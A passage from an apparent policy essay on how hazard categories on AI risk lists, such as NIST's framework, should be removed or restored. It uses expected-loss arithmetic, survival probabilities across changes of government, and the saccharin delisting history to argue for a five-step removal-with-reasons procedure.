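Now suppose that experts disagree about the epidemic. One group puts the probability at 1 percent and another at 0.01 percent. The second estimate gives an expected loss of only $5 million, so under the rule, the category should be removed. The ordinary average of the two estimates is about 0.5 percent, which gives an expected loss of about $250 million and a decision to keep the category. The geometric mean, which treats each tenfold difference as equal, is 0.1 percent. That gives an expected loss of $50 million and a decision to remove it. Neither average is plainly right, so the person who picks one also decides whether the category stays.

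One response is to compare the two possible mistakes. Keeping the category wastes $95 million if the lower estimate is right, while removing it costs $400 million if the higher one is right, which favors keeping it unless the lower estimate is much more credible. But the same reasoning could protect any category whose supporters describe a large enough disaster. If the loss were $50 trillion, the rule would allow removal only if the disaster's probability were below 1 in 500,000, and no panel could show that an unprecedented event is that unlikely. For such hazards, it is more useful to ask whether spending the same testing budget on another catastrophe would prevent more harm.

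Under the rule, removal may also be sensible if *C* rises while the evidence about the hazard stays the same, but officials should then give cost as the reason and not imply that the danger has gone. They should also check whether the cost comes from the category itself or from a duty attached to it, because dropping an expensive test while continuing to name the hazard may save most of the money.

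### How long a listing survives

In practice, each new government gets another chance to remove a category, but the decision rule treats removal as a single careful choice. If each new government removes the category with probability *p*, independently of the others, and nobody restores it, the chance that it survives *n* changes of government is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an invented *p* of 30 percent, a category has about a one-in-three chance of surviving three changes.

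If a hazard is on two lists, and the decisions about removing it from each are independent and equally risky, the chance that at least one listing survives is 1 − [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]<sup>2</sup>. The second list gives no extra protection if a single decision removes the hazard from both.

| Changes of government | One list | Two lists, independent decisions | Two lists, same decision |
|---|---|---|---|
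| 1 | 70% | 91% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 57% | 34% |
| 5 | 17% | 31% | 17% |

A constant *p* is a simplification, since a category is probably most at risk in its first years.

Independent lists also make errors last longer. If the hazard isn't real, the third column gives the chance that at least one wrong listing survives. California's saccharin listings are an example. The state had listed the acid form because state law required it to follow NTP and the International Agency for Research on Cancer. When both changed their conclusions, California removed it, as the state's hazard assessment office (OEHHA) announced in *Saccharin Delisted Effective April 6, 2001* (2001). But California's own experts had listed sodium saccharin, so a state committee had to reconsider the evidence, and that listing lasted until January 2003, according to OEHHA's *Sodium Saccharin Delisted from the List of Chemicals*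 (2003).

EPA took much longer to remove saccharin from its hazardous waste lists, where it was listed solely because of the suspected cancer risk. EPA granted another petition from the Calorie Control Council in *Hazardous Waste Management System; Identification and Listing of Hazardous Waste* (2010), after publishing a proposal and taking comments. It relied largely on the evaluations by NTP and the international agency, but the removal took effect only in January 2011, more than ten years after NTP's removal.

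Ideally, a hazard would appear on two lists controlled by different officials, so that a new president could not remove it from both. If a strong new study came out, both bodies would still promptly review their entries.

### Removal with reasons

AI lists need a procedure that allows removal but makes a reversal visible and easy to undo. NIST, a safety institute or a company could adopt these five steps:

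1. Give notice. Publish the exact words to be deleted and allow, say, 60 days for comments.
2. Publish reasons. State whether the ground is new evidence, cost, overlap with another rule or a change of policy, and answer the main objections.
3. Get an outside review. Ask experts whom the officials seeking removal did not choose to assess the evidence about the hazard. Publish their answer, including any dissent.
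4. Archive the old text at a permanent address, with a note on when and why it lost its official status.
5. State what would bring the category back, such as a particular test result or kind of incident.

The outside reviewers should advise rather than decide, as the Clean Air Act's scientific committee does, because a majority of them can be wrong, as probably happened with saccharin. Officials could overrule the reviewers but would have to explain why they disagreed.

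The review also needs a deadline. NTP took about four years to act on the saccharin request, and a four-year review of an AI category could end after the systems it covered had left the market. If the reviewers have not reported within six months, officials should be free to proceed without the report and say so.

The last two steps matter because a removed category can return. Suppose each new government restores a missing category with probability *r*. Over many changes of government, removals and returns balance, and the category is listed *r* ÷ (*p* + *r*) of the time. With *p* at 30 percent, raising *r* from 10 to 50 percent increases that share from 25 to about 63 percent. Restoring a category from its old text, with the reasons for its removal and a test for restoring it, is much less work than starting from nothing.

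### Misinformation as a hard case

The White House's instruction to NIST to remove misinformation from its AI risk framework is hard to judge, because officials can be wrong about which statements are false, but AI can also produce convincing lies cheaply and in bulk.

Under the procedure, NIST would first publish the passages it meant to delete. Its reasons for deleting them would probably concern free speech rather than new evidence. NIST could still give those reasons, but readers would know that the removal was a reversal.

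The reviewers would then consider only the factual question. They could start with the British experiments on political persuasion by chatbots, which show that the hazard exists but don't establish how much harm it does in real elections. The decision rule would not produce an answer here, because *P* is fairly high, *L* is disputed, and much of *C* is a possible loss of free expression that nobody can quantify convincingly.

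A likely result is a narrower category that covers deception but not opinions. If NIST removed the whole subject instead, it could say it would reconsider if, for example, a court or election authority found that AI-generated forgeries had kept people from voting.

This procedure would not stop a determined White House. NIST could complete all five steps and still delete everything, or the president could order it to skip them, because only Congress could make the procedure binding. Even so, a company reading the new framework would learn that the government had removed misinformation because of a change in policy, not because of evidence that AI cannot mislead people.

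### Does this favor categories already on the list?

Critics could fairly object that many AI categories got onto lists with less scrutiny than this procedure would require to remove them. President Biden's 2023 order, for example, named its dangers without a comment period. If removal now requires notice, reasons and outside review, whoever wrote the first list gains a lasting advantage over people with better ideas, and less attention is left for hazards that nobody thought of in 2023.

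Additions should go through the same steps as removals, and NIST has begun to do this by taking comments on its draft classification of attacks on AI agents. Categories that never went through such a process should get one early review in which their supporters have to make the case for them again. After that, the list's owner could review all the entries every three years and consider removals and additions together, so that a new hazard competes with an old one for testing time. Entries should not expire automatically, because a government could then drop a hazard by doing nothing.

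Existing categories would keep some advantage, since a list needs a default when the evidence is evenly balanced. The default could depend on the size of the possible harm. A category for a modest harm would lapse unless the reviewers found good evidence for it, while one for a catastrophic harm would stay unless they found good evidence against it. This rule would openly favor some existing categories and give people an incentive to describe the hazards they want listed as catastrophic, so the outside reviewers should judge the size of the harm as well as its probability.
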